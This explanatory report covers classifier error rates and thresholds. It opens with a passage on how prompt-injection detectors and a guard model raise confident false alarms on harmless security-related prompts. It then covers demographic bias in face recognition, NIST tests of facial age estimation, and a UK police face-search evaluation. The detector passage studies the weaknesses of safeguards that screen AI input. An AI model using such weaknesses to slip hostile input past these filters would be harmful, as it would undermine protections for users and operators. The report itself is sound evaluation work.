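Sometimes the scores overlap so much that no threshold gives acceptable errors. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three prompt-injection detectors and tested them on several kinds of text. At a threshold of 0.5, the best detector had an F1 of 98.8% and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts in the main test. At the same threshold, it flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts, taken from public collections. They chose these prompts by topic to provoke false alarms, so the 31.4% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

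They then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in small steps, on five training runs of each detector. No threshold on any run combined an F1 of at least 95% with an FPR of 10% or less on those harmless prompts. With F1 held at 95% or more, the lowest FPR averaged 22.6% for the best detector, and 24.1% and 27.7% for the other two.

A small change of threshold can't correct errors made with high confidence. In one training run, the best detector scored 32.1% of a larger set of difficult harmless prompts at 0.9 or higher, and 62.8% at 0.1 or lower. Most of its false alarms were therefore far above the threshold, with scores similar to those of real attacks. Rescaling the scores to make them more accurate as probabilities didn't help, because it left their order unchanged. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a related weakness in Qwen3Guard, a guard model that ranked unsafe content well but made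 comparatively many errors with more than 90% confidence.

The sweep also showed that F1 is little help in choosing a threshold. Shire and Kim trained the best detector five times, changing only the random starting conditions, and the threshold with the highest F1 on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. F1 on the test data was nearly the same each time because it barely changed over a wide range of thresholds. A threshold that suits one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the developer trains both on the same data.

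Tuning the threshold for F1 can also increase false alarms. ProtectAI's detector had an F1 of 90.4% at its default threshold of 0.5 and flagged 21.6% of the larger set of difficult harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold to 0.002, which gave the best F1 on the validation data, raised F1 to 92.9% and the share of those prompts flagged to 32.2%.

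## How much do face recognition errors differ between groups?

Much of the debate about bias in face recognition goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), a study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by sex and skin type. They then ran the photographs through three companies' gender classifiers, which guess a person's sex from a single image. IBM's classifier classified 87.9% of the people correctly. It misclassified 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women, 12.0% of darker-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

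Grother and colleagues object that people widely cited these results as evidence about face recognition, which Buolamwini and Gebru had not tested. A gender classifier sorts one photograph into categories its developers built in. A recognition algorithm converts each of two photographs into a list of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. Either can fail badly on a group that the other handles well. Grother and colleagues still treat the work as a cautionary tale because it showed that a person's group can strongly affect how software analyzes a face, and that some developers do much better than others.

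### NIST's 2019 study

To measure the effect in recognition itself, Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. US agencies had taken or collected four sets of photographs: police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs and border crossing photographs. The first three sets mostly meet the standards for portraits, but the border photographs don't because officers take them quickly and in difficult light. The mugshots came with race labels. For the other sets, the study used country of birth, and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration so that birthplace could roughly stand in for race.

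A false positive here is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

For the comparison by origin, the researchers paired each of about 442,000 photographs from immigration applications with each of a similar number showing other people, and ran the resulting 195 billion pairs through 126 one-to-one algorithms. They set each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons on mugshots. The table shows results for two of the more accurate algorithms, one from Imperial College London and one from the Chinese company Yitu. It covers only pairs in which both photographs show men aged 35 to 50 born in the same country.

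| Country of birth | False matches per 100,000 pairs, Imperial | False matches per 100,000 pairs, Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3 | 3 |
| India | 26 | 4 |
| Ghana | 62 | 19 |
| China | 102 | 3 |
| Vietnam | 148 | 11 |
| Somalia | 676 | 251 |

Most algorithms, including Imperial's, had their highest false match rates on people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, somewhat lower rates on people from South Asia and Central America, and the lowest on Eastern Europeans. At the same threshold, Imperial's algorithm falsely matched about 5% of pairs of Somali women aged 35 to 50. Grother and colleagues compare a hundredfold rise in false matches to protecting an account with a two-digit PIN instead of a four-digit one.

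Yitu's algorithm confused Chinese men with one another no more often than Polish men, and several other algorithms developed in China also had low false match rates on East Asian faces. According to NIST's later slides on the study, some Chinese algorithms had higher false match rates in Europe. But algorithms don't always do better on faces from their developer's region. Those from Alphaface, Deepglint and SenseTime, all Chinese developers, had the usual high rates across East Asia, and the few algorithms from India and Bangladesh did no better on South Asian faces.

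The most likely explanation is training data. Yitu had said that it trained on roughly a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. But Grother and colleagues tested every algorithm as a black box and did not investigate causes, so the study shows only that high error rates on East Asian faces are avoidable. Yitu's result for Somali men also shows that an algorithm can do well on a group for which other algorithms have high error rates and still do badly on another group.

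The groups ranked differently in the American mugshots. With the threshold set to give one false match per 10,000 pairs of white men, Imperial's algorithm had about 2.5 times that rate for Black men, 10 times for Black women, 47 times for American Indian men and 68 times for American Indian women. Most algorithms had their worst rate on American Indian women, a group that the comparison by country of birth did not include.

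Women had two to five times as many false matches as men in the one-to-one tests, and the difference appeared with most algorithms and sets of photographs. False match rates were lowest for middle-aged adults and rose towards the oldest adults and youngest children. These effects compound, so an elderly woman from West Africa faces a far higher rate than her sex, age or origin alone would suggest.

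Grother and colleagues chose not to average the differences across all the algorithms, and they compare doing so to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A border agency or a bank normally runs one algorithm, so it needs the figures for that algorithm.

### Missed matches and the quality of the photograph

In the mugshots, Grother and colleagues found the fewest false negatives for Black people and the most for Asian and American Indian people. In the border photographs, they found more false negatives for people born in Africa and the Caribbean than for others, especially among older people. Two readers who each saw only one of these tests could therefore draw opposite conclusions about which group the technology serves worst.

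The photographs probably explain much of the reversal. American police take mugshots under a standard that NIST helped write in the 1990s and that deliberately allows for both dark and light skin. At the border, bright light behind the traveller often leaves dark-skinned faces underexposed. Grother and colleagues saw this when they looked at the images, but they did not measure brightness or contrast. They also warn that the mugshot result may have nothing to do with race, because faces change with age and the time between a person's two photographs may have differed between groups.

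False matches are harder to fix with better photography. NIST explains that they occur even between pristine images, because an algorithm can give higher similarity scores to every pair of faces from one group. This can happen when developers train the algorithm on too few faces from that group.

In Imperial's mugshot results, Black women had more false matches but fewer misses than white women, the same pattern as in the earlier two-group example. At one strict threshold, the algorithm missed 0.36% of matches for Black women and 0.77% for white women, but it made at least twice as many false matches between Black women as between white women. If a report had given only misses, Black women would have appeared to be the better-served group. American Indian women had more errors of both kinds than either group, with 1.7% of matches missed and about 50 false matches per 100,000 pairs.

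### Choosing the impostors

A false match rate also depends on which strangers the testers compare. Evaluators traditionally paired people at random. Most random pairs differ in sex, age or origin, so even a weak algorithm can tell the two people apart. Suppose a test covers two sexes, five age groups and 24 countries, with every combination equally common. Only one random pair in 240 would share all three. If every false match came from those pairs, their false match rate would be 240 times the published rate.

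Real algorithms also confuse some people from different groups, so the actual multiple is smaller. Grother and colleagues cite a study by the US Department of Homeland Security and the contractor SAIC, in which a leading commercial algorithm's false match rate was a hundred times higher for people paired by age, sex and race than for people paired at random. In Grother and colleagues' own test, pairing people of the same age, sex and country raised the rate more than tenfold within each country. A hundredfold increase would turn an advertised rate of one in 33,000 into one in 330.

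The false match rate for matched pairs is more realistic for security, because someone who wants to travel on a stolen passport will look for one whose owner is the same sex and similar in age and appearance. Australia's foreign ministry therefore pairs only people of the same sex in the tests it sponsors. Testers who use matched pairs to set the threshold set it higher, so they also report more misses. Two vendors could quote the same false match rate for products that differ greatly in security because one tested on random strangers and the other on lookalikes.

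The type of photograph also affects error rates. Grother and colleagues set thresholds on mugshots and then applied them to immigration photographs. For a few algorithms, this produced high false match rates for nearly every country, although both sets consist of well-lit portraits.

### More recent algorithms

The 2019 algorithms are now old, but NIST also tests newer one-to-one algorithms and last updated its table of results on March 5, 2025. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, then measures the rate separately in 50 groups by comparing pairs of different people from the same group. The groups combine five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. The table lists each algorithm's best and worst group.

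Paravision's *A Critical Choice*, published by an American developer, reproduces some of these figures to promote its own product. According to Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias*, the company used results from June 2024 and compared itself with the 25 vendors that had the fewest missed matches overall. Its algorithm and the runner-up by worst-group rate had these results:

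| Algorithm | Matches missed overall | Best group's false match rate | Worst group's false match rate | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision 013 | 0.19% | 0 | 0.086% | Eastern European males aged 12 to 20 |
| Toshiba 008 | 0.17% | Above 0 | 0.439% | West African women over 65 |

Paravision's algorithm made no false matches in that group's sample, but this doesn't prove that it never would. The zero also makes the ratio of the worst error rate to the best meaningless, so a buyer has to look at the rates themselves. Toshiba's algorithm made a false match in about one in 228 comparisons for its worst group, against about one in 33,000 overall. For every vendor in the top 25 except Paravision, the worst group was elderly West African women. The highest worst-group rate among the 25 was more than 24 times Paravision's, or above 2%.

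The overall rate of 0.00003 must give much more weight to easier comparisons than a plain average of the 50 group rates would. Even if Toshiba's algorithm had made no false matches outside the worst group, that average would be 0.000088, almost three times as high. Part of the gap between the overall rate and the worst group's rate therefore comes from how NIST chose the pairs, and the rest comes from real differences between groups.

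### Are the best algorithms free of bias?

Commentators soon drew opposite conclusions from NIST's study. Buolamwini called it "a comprehensive rebuttal" to vendors who said the industry had overcome bias, as Biometric Update reported in *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. A month later, McLaughlin and Castro (2020) argued in *The Critics Were Wrong*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that the best algorithms are neither racist nor sexist. Parker similarly wrote in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, for the Security Industry Association, a trade body, that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences between groups.

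Grother and colleagues at NIST used the word "undetectable" only for differences in false positives from some developers' one-to-many algorithms, the kind that search a database. They named six developers: Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. The finding did not extend to misses, or to the one-to-one algorithms that check a passport or unlock a phone. The underlying tests compared error rates for Black and white adults aged 20 to 40 in mugshots, so they could not have revealed differences among the elderly or between countries. Many other search algorithms produced markedly more false positives for Black women, in some cases about ten times as many.

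The finding still shows that a developer can build an accurate search algorithm without large differences between these groups, and NIST notes in its summary of the study that the most equitable search algorithms also rank among the most accurate. But the most accurate algorithms aren't necessarily equitable. McLaughlin and Castro count an algorithm from the Russian company NTechLab among the most accurate, and Grother and colleagues use the same algorithm to illustrate how similarity scores differ between groups.

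The think tank's case for one-to-one algorithms has a similar weakness. McLaughlin and Castro analysed NIST's published results for 17 of the highest-ranked algorithms. At the thresholds NIST set to give a false match rate of 0.01% for white men, more than half had rates of 0.03% or less for Black men, Asian men and white women. That comparison leaves out Black women, Asian women and American Indians, who had some of the highest rates in the study. The 17 also include Imperial's algorithm, with its 68-fold difference between American Indian women and white men.

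McLaughlin and Castro concede that the result can depend on the threshold. At least six of the most accurate search algorithms had more false positives for Black men than for white men at one threshold, and fewer at another. Nobody could summarize such an algorithm's bias in a single number, or even say which group it disadvantages, without knowing the threshold the operator chose.

A better argument for the industry is that an error rate many times higher for one group than another may still be very low. Parker points out that Imperial's rate for Black women in mugshots was only 0.1%, although that was ten times the rate for white men. Only four of 116 algorithms exceeded 1% for any group in the mugshots. A rate of 0.1% may well be good enough for a phone that occasionally compares a thief's face with its owner's.

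Small error rates matter more in searches, which compare one face with many. Parker mentions the 250 passengers on a flight as an example of a database small enough to limit false positives. Suppose someone not booked on the flight walks up to the gate, and all 250 passengers share that person's race and sex. At Imperial's mugshot rates, a white man would have a 2.5% chance of a false match and a Black woman a 22% chance.

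Parker also quotes NIST as saying that group differences are "much smaller" than earlier reports had suggested. In the original, Grother and colleagues were comparing missed matches with the 35% error rate from *Gender Shades*. They did not say this about false matches, where they found the largest differences.

Parker's doubts about the figures for Somalia are more reasonable. One leading algorithm had a false match rate of about 1% for Somalis and 0.07% for Ethiopians, although the two countries are neighbours with closely related populations. Parker suspects labelling errors or differences in how officials took the photographs, but the cause remains unknown. Grother and colleagues had considered and rejected mislabelled data and scarce data as explanations. The rate for Somali men rested on 1.7 million comparisons of 1,974 people, and rates were also high when they compared Somalis with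 Ethiopians, which could not result from listing the same person twice under one nationality. Headscarves might contribute to the rate for women, but the men almost never wore anything on their heads.

### How far accuracy narrows the gap

More accurate algorithms have smaller gaps between groups in their rates of missed matches. Grother and colleagues found that miss rates on the border photographs ranged from about 0.1% to more than 10% depending on the algorithm, but varied only two- or threefold between countries for the more accurate algorithms. Choosing a good algorithm therefore helps every group more than closing the gap within a bad one would. McLaughlin and Castro cite an algorithm from the Dutch company VisionLabs that missed Somalis four times as often as Salvadorans. Its miss rate for Somalis was 0.63%, so the difference was less than half a percentage point.

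Accuracy rankings usually compare how many matches algorithms miss at a fixed overall false match rate, so they don't show which groups the false matches affect. A buyer who went by the ranking alone would have chosen Toshiba's algorithm over Paravision's because it missed slightly fewer matches, even though its worst group had five times as many false matches. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that developers who enter NIST's tests have a strong incentive to reduce misses for all groups, and said they planned to report results in a way that would push developers to equalize false matches as well.

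## What do tests of facial age estimation show about averages?

Facial age estimation is more like a content filter than face recognition is, because it scores a single input instead of comparing two. NIST's current tests of this software began in September 2023 and are ongoing. NIST publishes error rates by age, sex, region of birth, type of photograph and threshold, so readers can see differences that a single average hides.

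Developers send NIST finished programs, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers never see. In May 2024 the first edition of the study by Hanaoka and colleagues covered six algorithms, and NIST announced that none of them clearly outperformed the others. The August 2025 edition covers 33, each labelled with its developer's name and a version number. The photographs come from four US government sources:

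| Source | Photographs | People | How officials took them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications in Mexico | 6.2 million | 5.7 million | At consulates, mostly live, with some photographs of prints |
| Border crossings | 2.7 million | 0.6 million | With a webcam, in a hurry, often at an angle or in poor light |
| Police mugshots | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | With standard equipment and lighting |
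| Immigration applications | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | At office interviews, against a plain background, without glasses |

The immigration application photographs are the most useful for comparing groups, because they show people from all over the world. Hanaoka and colleagues use country of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity, grouping 34 countries into six regions.

Under the Challenge-25 rule, a false positive is a minor who passes because the system estimates their age at 25 or more. A false negative is an adult who needs a further check because the system estimates their age at below 25.

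### Why mean error is the wrong measure

The mean absolute error (MAE) doesn't show whether guesses were too high or too low. For a 17-year-old, a guess eight years too high lets a minor through and a guess eight years too low correctly stops one, but both add the same amount to the MAE. In *FATE*, a conference talk on the tests, Hanaoka (2025) called MAE a "generic performance indicator" and pointed out that errors can be asymmetric.

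Algorithms with similar MAEs can differ widely in how much of their error comes from overestimating age. On the Mexican visa photographs, ROC's roc-001 and the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology's neurotechnology-000 both had an MAE of about 4.5 years. But ROC's estimates were 4.0 years too high on average, while Neurotechnology's were 0.2 years too low. Overestimates therefore made up about 94% of ROC's total error and 48% of Neurotechnology's.

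The direction of an algorithm's average error doesn't reliably predict how many minors it will pass, either. On the application photographs, Neurotechnology's algorithm passed 35% of 17-year-olds under Challenge-25 and ROC's passed 7%, the opposite of what the visa results would suggest. The visa averages cover people from infancy to old age in one country, while Challenge-25 depends on how often the software estimates a minor's age at 25 or more.

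A lower average error also doesn't mean a better estimate for every person. The lowest MAE on the visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 2.6 years in August 2025. But none of the newer algorithms beat the best 2014 algorithm on more than 67% of the photographs.

### A lower mean error, but more minors let through

Suppose a shop is choosing between innovatrics-001, from a Slovak company, and idemia-001, from a French one. On application photographs of people aged 18 to 24, Innovatrics has the lower MAE, 2.3 years against 2.6. Hanaoka and colleagues also give the share of 17-year-olds each algorithm passes under Challenge-25:

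| 17-year-olds | Passed by Innovatrics | Passed by Idemia |
|---|---|---|
| Girls born in East Africa | 17% ± 4 | 4% ± 2 |
| Boys born in East Africa | 2% ± 1 | 1% ± 1 |
| Girls born in East Asia | 1.4% ± 0.5 | 2.3% ± 0.7 |
| Boys born in East Asia | 0.4% ± 0.3 | 0.7% ± 0.4 |
| Girls born in Eastern Europe | 2% ± 1 | 0.3% ± 0.3 |
| Boys born in Eastern Europe | 0% | 0% |

The algorithm with the lower average error passes about four times as many East African girls as the other. The gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is almost three times its standard error even if each margin is only one standard error. The small differences for East Asians, where Innovatrics does slightly better, could easily be due to chance. A shop that tested both algorithms only on East European boys would find no difference.

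Part of the problem is that this MAE comes from adults. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, Idemia has the lower MAE for both boys (2.0 years against 2.4) and girls (2.5 against 3.4). A buyer who asked for the MAE on minors would have ranked these two algorithms correctly.

Mean absolute error (MAE) doesn't reliably predict how many minors a system will pass. For girls aged 14 to 17, yoti-001, from the British company Yoti, has the same MAE as Innovatrics, 3.4 years, but it passes 9.0% of them, while Innovatrics passes 2.4%. Nominder's nominder-001 has a higher MAE for the same girls, 3.9 years, but passes only 2.1%.

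MAE is still useful for ruling out bad algorithms. On application photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds, hzailu-001 has the highest MAE, at 5.9 years, and it passes 52% of 17-year-olds. But the ten algorithms with an MAE between 2.2 and 2.6 years pass anywhere from 1.9% to 6.4% of 17-year-olds. A buyer choosing among the leading products learns little from differences in MAE of a few tenths of a year.

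### The group with the most errors varies

Among 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms passed a larger share of girls than of boys. Differences by region are less consistent. Neurotechnology's first algorithm passed 84% ± 4 of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa and 6% ± 2 of those born in Eastern Europe. Dermalog's dermalog-001 passed 31% ± 5 of East European girls, its highest rate, but only 4% ± 2 of East European boys.

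A new version can also greatly reduce one group's errors and leave another's almost unchanged. Neurotechnology's second algorithm, submitted nine months after its first, lowered the MAE on application photographs of young adults from 3.7 to 3.2 years. The share of 17-year-old West African boys it wrongly passed fell from 84% to 10%. The rate for East Asian boys of the same age went from 36% to 37%, which became the highest false positive rate among 17-year-old boys. An operator that knew only about the lower MAE might reasonably have assumed that the update helped every group.

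### How the ages in a test change the result

The closer a minor is to the age limit, the more likely the software is to pass them. Averaged over both sexes and all six regions, ROC's older algorithm, roc-000, had these rates under Challenge-25:

| True age | Share estimated at 25 or more |
|---|---|
| 14 | 2.0% |
| 15 | 3.7% |
| 16 | 6.3% |
| 17 | 10.3% |
| 18 | 13.8% |
| 19 | 21.6% |
| 20 | 29.5% |

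This algorithm would have a false positive rate of 5.6% in a test on equal numbers of people aged 14 to 17, 10.3% in a test on 17-year-olds alone, and 2.0% in a test on 14-year-olds alone. A vendor could therefore report a rate about five times lower by recruiting younger volunteers. The age limit for American alcohol sales is usually 21, so 18- to 20-year-olds count as under-age too. The same rule would pass almost a third of 20-year-olds, and a shop would have to raise the challenge age to 33 to bring that share below 1%.

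To combine ages into one figure, Hanaoka and colleagues propose a measure they call ineffectiveness:

ineffectiveness = Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ × FPRᵢ) / Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of the population aged i, pᵢ is the probability that someone of that age tries to get past the check, and FPRᵢ is the false positive rate at that age. They suppose that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, with the probability falling by a factor of about 2.7 for each year younger. They call this model ad hoc and expect analysts to replace it with local evidence. The 60% cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the result depends only on the ratios between the probabilities at different ages, not on their absolute level.

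They say the weights play down the younger ages, but their published results match weights that do the reverse, counting 14-year-olds about 20 times as heavily as 17-year-olds. Those reversed weights, applied to the rates for ages 14 to 17, reproduce the published Challenge-25 results for cognitec-000 (0.6%), roc-000 (3.0%) and hzailu-001 (29.3%). The formula they print for pᵢ also gives younger children more weight. The weights they describe in words would make the three results about 2.2%, 8.5% and 48%.

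The error rates at each age and the idea behind the measure are unaffected. But a reader who relied on the published average would greatly underestimate how often these algorithms let through the teenagers most likely to try.

### The price of a higher challenge age

The German company Cognitec's cognitec-000 is one of the better algorithms, and its results show what an operator gains and loses by raising the threshold. The second column below gives NIST's published weighted average, which mostly reflects 14-year-olds. The last column gives the calculated number of adults a perfect age estimator would send to a further check if every age from 18 to 71 were equally common.

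| Challenge age | Minors passed (weighted) | 17-year-olds passed | Adults sent to a further check | Same, with perfect estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3.0% ± 1.2 | 10% or more | 7.7% ± 0.5 | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.6% ± 0.4 | 2.7% | 13.9% ± 0.6 | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 0.6% | 20.2% ± 0.6 | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 0.6% or less | 26.4% ± 0.7 | 24.1% |

Raising the challenge age from 22 to 31 cuts the weighted false positive rate from 3.0% to 0.1%, but it also raises the share of adults who need a further check from one in 13 to more than a quarter. Nearly all of the drop in false positives is reached by a challenge age of 28. Going from 28 to 31 sends another 6% of adults to a further check without changing the published false positive rate.

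Most of those adults have to show identification because of the challenge age, not because the software misjudged them. With a challenge age of 31, even a perfect estimator would send 24.1% of adults to a further check, because the rule stops everyone aged 18 to 30. Hanaoka and colleagues defend counting these people as false negatives. They argue that operators need a challenge age only because the technology is imperfect. The count is a reasonable measure of the whole policy's burden, but even a much better algorithm would barely reduce it unless the operator also lowered the challenge age.

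The percentage of adults sent to a further check depends heavily on the ages of a website's visitors. If its adult visitors were spread evenly over ages 18 to 30, a perfect estimator would send 54% of them to a further check with a challenge age of 25, and all of them with a challenge age of 31.

No single challenge age suits every algorithm. An operator that wants to pass fewer than 5% of 17-year-olds needs a challenge age of 23 with idemia-002 but 32 with hzailu-001. If a law or contract requires only "Challenge-25", the level of protection therefore depends on which algorithm the operator buys.

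Adjusting the challenge age can also make an algorithm with a high MAE useful. Viante-000, from the United Arab Emirates, has an MAE of 5.0 years on application photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds, twice Cognitec's, and passes 37% of 17-year-olds under Challenge-25. But much of its error is consistent overestimation, which a higher threshold offsets. At a challenge age of 31, it passes fewer than 1% of 17-year-olds and sends 18.8% of adults to a further check. Cognitec's algorithm gives a similar result at a challenge age of 28, sending 20.2% of adults to a further check. With these thresholds, the two algorithms perform much more alike than their MAEs or Challenge-25 results suggest.

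### Photographs and repeated attempts

Some algorithms do far worse on one source of photographs than on another. Brno University of Technology's inbut-000 has an MAE of 2.8 years on mugshots of people aged 18 to 24 and 10.5 years on visa photographs of people the same age. The two sources differ in both the people and the kind of photograph, so the results don't show which matters more. Idemia-001's MAE stays between 2.1 and 2.8 years on all four sources, so such a large difference is avoidable.

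The border and application photographs make a fairer comparison because they show similar populations. The change from application photographs, taken in an office, to border webcam photographs is one kind of distribution shift. For boys aged 14 to 17, Cognitec's MAE rises from 1.9 years on the application photographs to 3.4 years on the border photographs. Its false positive rate, the share of these boys it passes under Challenge-25, rises from 0.5% to 5.1%. This rate increases about tenfold while the mean error less than doubles, because only the largest overestimates put a minor's estimated age past 25. Idemia-001's false positive rate for girls rises only from 1.2% to 1.5%.

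Errors also differ between individuals in ways that group averages can't show. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures. The six algorithms in the first edition almost always overestimated his age, typically by about five years, and Hanaoka and colleagues don't know why. If software overestimated a teenager's age as consistently, it could repeatedly let that teenager through while always rejecting a classmate of the same age, sex and origin.

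Besides this steady error, the estimates for Kalina varied from day to day, although he always held the camera the same way. Estimates also varied within a one-minute video of a NIST researcher as he talked, smiled, frowned and took off his glasses.

This variation matters if users can try again. Suppose a 17-year-old's estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 2. The chance of reaching 25 is 6.7% on one attempt and 29% at least once in five independent attempts. Attempts a few seconds apart would be less independent, but the user could change the lighting or put on glasses. NIST's results don't cover repeat attempts, make-up, disguises or photographs of somebody else. They therefore describe the age estimator alone, and a determined teenager may get past the complete product more often than they suggest.

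### Results from 2026

The lowest false positive rate has fallen only slightly. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reported that Idemia had the lowest Challenge-25 rate in October 2024, at 2.4% ± 1.1. That matches idemia-001's average for 17-year-olds over the 12 combinations of sex and region, so it is probably the same measure. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that Dermalog had the lowest rate in May 2026, at 1.7% ± 1.0. The margins overlap, so Dermalog's rate may not be a real improvement on Idemia's.

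Dermalog's own progress is much clearer. If the measure is the same, its rate fell from 15.2% for the version it submitted in January 2025 to 1.7% for the new one. Biometric Update also reports that differences between groups are shrinking among the newest algorithms. It says, for example, that Innovatrics reduced its MAE for East African men and women to below 3.5 years. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many East African 17-year-old girls the new version passes, which was the earlier version's weakness.

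Even the lowest average can hide a much higher rate in one group. In August 2025, idemia-002 had the lowest average pass rate for 17-year-olds, at 1.9%. It passed none of the boys born in East Africa or Eastern Europe, but 7% ± 2 of the girls born in West Africa.

Rankings still depend on the measure. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported that, in February 2026, ROC's newest algorithm had one of the ten lowest MAEs for every group except East Asians but ranked only 25th by false positive rate for ages 17 to 22. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) found that rankings also change with the weighting of ages, the groups tested, photo resolution and the threshold.

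NIST has made these differences easier to look up. In January 2026 it added MAE broken down by the number of pixels between a person's eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. This helps operators whose cameras produce small or distant faces. NIST also publishes a report card for each algorithm, with plots of how many 16-year-olds it passes and how many 25-year-olds it stops at different challenge ages. The cards break down errors by sex, region and source of photograph, and include the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequal error rates are across regions. A buyer can look up the error rates for the intended challenge age instead of relying on a rank.

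### From the test to a deployed age check

Regulators now accept facial age estimation as a way to control access to websites. In January 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, included it among the methods that can be "highly effective" under the Online Safety Act (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*). Ofcom has since noted that current methods separate adults from children reasonably well, but far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

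Australia sets the minimum age for social media accounts at 16. In NIST's August 2025 results, even the best algorithm needed a challenge age of 20 to pass fewer than 5% of 15-year-olds on good office photographs. At that threshold, most people aged 16 to 19 would have to prove their age another way, even though the law allows them an account. A lower challenge age would reduce that number but let more 15-year-olds through.

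NIST's figures can't replace an operator's own error rates. A deployed check combines the estimator with a camera, a test that a live person is present and a second method for people who fail. The people it checks may also differ from immigration applicants in age and origin. NIST states that its programme neither certifies products nor tests the whole process.

Operators also can't calculate the most important rate, the share of minors the software passes, even from complete records of live traffic. If the software stops an adult who then shows an identity document, the operator learns of the false negative, but nobody asks for a document when the software passes a 17-year-old, so that false positive goes undetected. To measure the rate, the operator would have to test the product on people whose ages it already knows, with enough 16- and 17-year-olds of each sex and origin to calculate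 separate rates.

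## What did tests of a police face-search system find at different thresholds?

The British government commissioned a test of a face-search system that police already used thousands of times a month. The test used people whose identities the testers knew. The system searches the Police National Database (PND), which holds about 19 million photographs of people taken when police detained them. After a crime, investigators use it to try to identify someone in a picture, often from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live systems that scan passers-by.

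The software compares the picture with the database and returns a list of the most similar faces. Two settings limit the list: a maximum number of candidates, and a threshold that each candidate's similarity score must reach. According to the *Summary* (2025) of the test from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, a trained operator then compares the candidates with the picture by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it again. Officers must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and look for other evidence before they act. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

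### How the laboratory tested the software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the software behind these searches, FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5 from the German company Cognitec. The laboratory used 3,914 photographs, from custody-style portraits to outdoor selfies, of 401 volunteers. The volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets; 168 were white, 111 Black, 98 Asian, and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The laboratory searched for their faces among about 180,000 real custody images, roughly 30,000 for each combination of three ethnic groups and two sexes.

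The true positive rate (TPR) comes from 3,513 searches in which the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) comes from 3,914 other searches in which the database contained no photograph of the volunteer.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, an accuracy of 99.9%. But at that setting, a search for someone who isn't in the database also returns a list of faces, all of them wrong, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is essentially 100%.

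### Error rates at each threshold

The laboratory also calculated both rates at five thresholds:

| Threshold | TPR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

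As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap between the rates for Black and white women shrinks from 57 percentage points to 10, while the ratio between those rates grows from about 5 to about 100. The invented filter with two groups of users behaved the same way.

The laboratory tested whether differences between groups were statistically significant. It compared false positives at a threshold of 0.8, because there were enough of them to compare, and missed matches at 0.9. No group had any false positives at 0.9.

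| Group | FPIR at 0.8 | TPR at 0.8 | TPR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black | 5.5% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| White women | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the overall FPIR was 2.7%, but few groups had a rate close to that. The rate for Black people was 5.5% overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

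Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the false positives, but the software then misses 17% of the matches for Black men, compared with 1% for Asian men. A miss can leave a crime unsolved or a missing person unidentified, though it doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion.

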